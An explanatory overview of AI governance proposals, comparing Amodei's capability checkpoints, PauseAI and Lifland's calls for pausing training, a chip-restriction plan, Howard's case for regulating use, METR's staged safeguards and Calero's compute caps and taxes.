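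Amodei has suggested a system of checkpoints that could restrict both training and deployment. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, once a model reached a set level of ability, its developer would need evidence of specific safety properties before developing it further or deploying it. The evidence could differ for the two steps. A sealed network and a working shutdown mechanism might justify more training, while deployment would also require safeguards against misuse that are hard to defeat.

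All such policies depend on the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step in AI development is. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) calls this risk evaluation and distinguishes it from capability restraint, the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. A government could have the legal power to stop a training run and still not know when to use it.

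### Four positions

PauseAI and the MIRI researchers would limit training first. PauseAI argues partly that rules on usage require possibly millions of users to comply, whereas rules on deployment or training require only a small number of developers to comply. It also wants developers to prove that a model is safe before they get permission to train it, and suggests banning training data that teaches hacking or how to make biological weapons. Such a data ban would reduce misuse without limiting who may use the model, but it would also leave honest security engineers with a weaker tool.

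Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, takes a similar position. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and resume slowly only if China seemed determined to race regardless. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. They disagree mainly about time. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. If one or two years were enough, a slowdown within the United States might suffice.

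A proposal from October 2026 would limit training while leaving existing models in use. Researchers from Berkeley, Oxford and elsewhere want manufacturers to stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run finished ones. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of the group argue that anyone cheating would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to get well beyond today's best models, which would be hard to hide. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Wesley Holliday, a philosopher in the group, suggests a pause of about ten years. The plan would still need deployment limits on existing models, but the new chips might help, because manufacturers could design them to run only approved models.

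The opposite position is to regulate use instead of development. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argues that general-purpose models, like computers and pens, can always be misused, and that the only way to make one safe is to limit the public to a narrow, controlled service. The few people with full access would then become much more powerful than everyone else, which would give others a strong reason to bribe or steal their way in. A licensing board for frontier models could become the most powerful group in the world.

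So Howard rejects both structured access and limits on training. He would instead regulate use by holding people liable for the harm they do with AI, requiring them to disclose when they connect it to sensitive systems, and securing targets such as chemical laboratories. He would also support open-source models, so that as many people as possible could help with defence. These measures work even against a robber with an open-weight model. But liability has little effect on an attacker who doesn't expect to survive or who can't pay for the damage.

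Howard's argument about accidents is weaker now than when he made it. He wrote that models only calculate numbers and can't cause harm until someone uses them, so "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity". That is true of a file of weights on a disk, but not of reinforcement learning with tools, where the model acts during training. Howard could reply that such a training run is itself a use of the model, but then his rules on use would have to apply inside the laboratory.

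METR wants safeguards at every stage, which is closest to the middle row of the worked comparison. This doesn't require knowing in advance whether misuse or accidents will be worse. The drawback is that a developer has to protect against both, and the protection may fail if the model is capable enough. METR and PauseAI would give the same advice about a model too dangerous for its developer to handle, but METR would let development continue until that point and PauseAI generally wouldn't.

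In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, Calero chooses between a cap and a tax based on how harm grows as AI advances. He prefers a cap if harm jumps once AI passes some level, as he thinks it would with misalignment and catastrophic misuse, because exceeding that level even slightly could be disastrous. If harm rises gradually, as he thinks it would with unemployment, he prefers a tax, which lets the most valuable uses continue and discourages the rest.

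Calero's cap would apply to all the computation a company uses for research and development in a year, since that is where most improvements in method come from. A company might pay no tax on its first 50 units, pay a rising tax on the next 50 and be forbidden to use more than 100. A separate cap would stop the company from using its whole allowance on one giant training run. The company could raise its yearly cap by getting a safety case approved. To address unemployment, Calero proposes a tax on deployment that rises with the model's ability, but only if more capable models turn out to replace workers.

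Calero departs from the usual pairing because he would address catastrophic misuse by restricting research, not deployment. He argues that the danger comes mainly from more capable models rather than wider use. That is a good reason not to rely on a deployment tax, which would hardly deter a terrorist, but a weaker argument against vetting users, which could keep a terrorist from using the model at all.

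Calero acknowledges that a company could evade his rules by splitting itself in two or recording research as customer service. He also acknowledges that caps on each company would hold back only the leaders, so others would catch up, and that customers could avoid a high deployment tax by switching to open-weight models. Because central decisions are slow, he suggests automatic triggers that tighten the limits when a measurement passes a set level. He accepts that a complete pause could be right if there is no good early sign of where the dangerous abilities begin.
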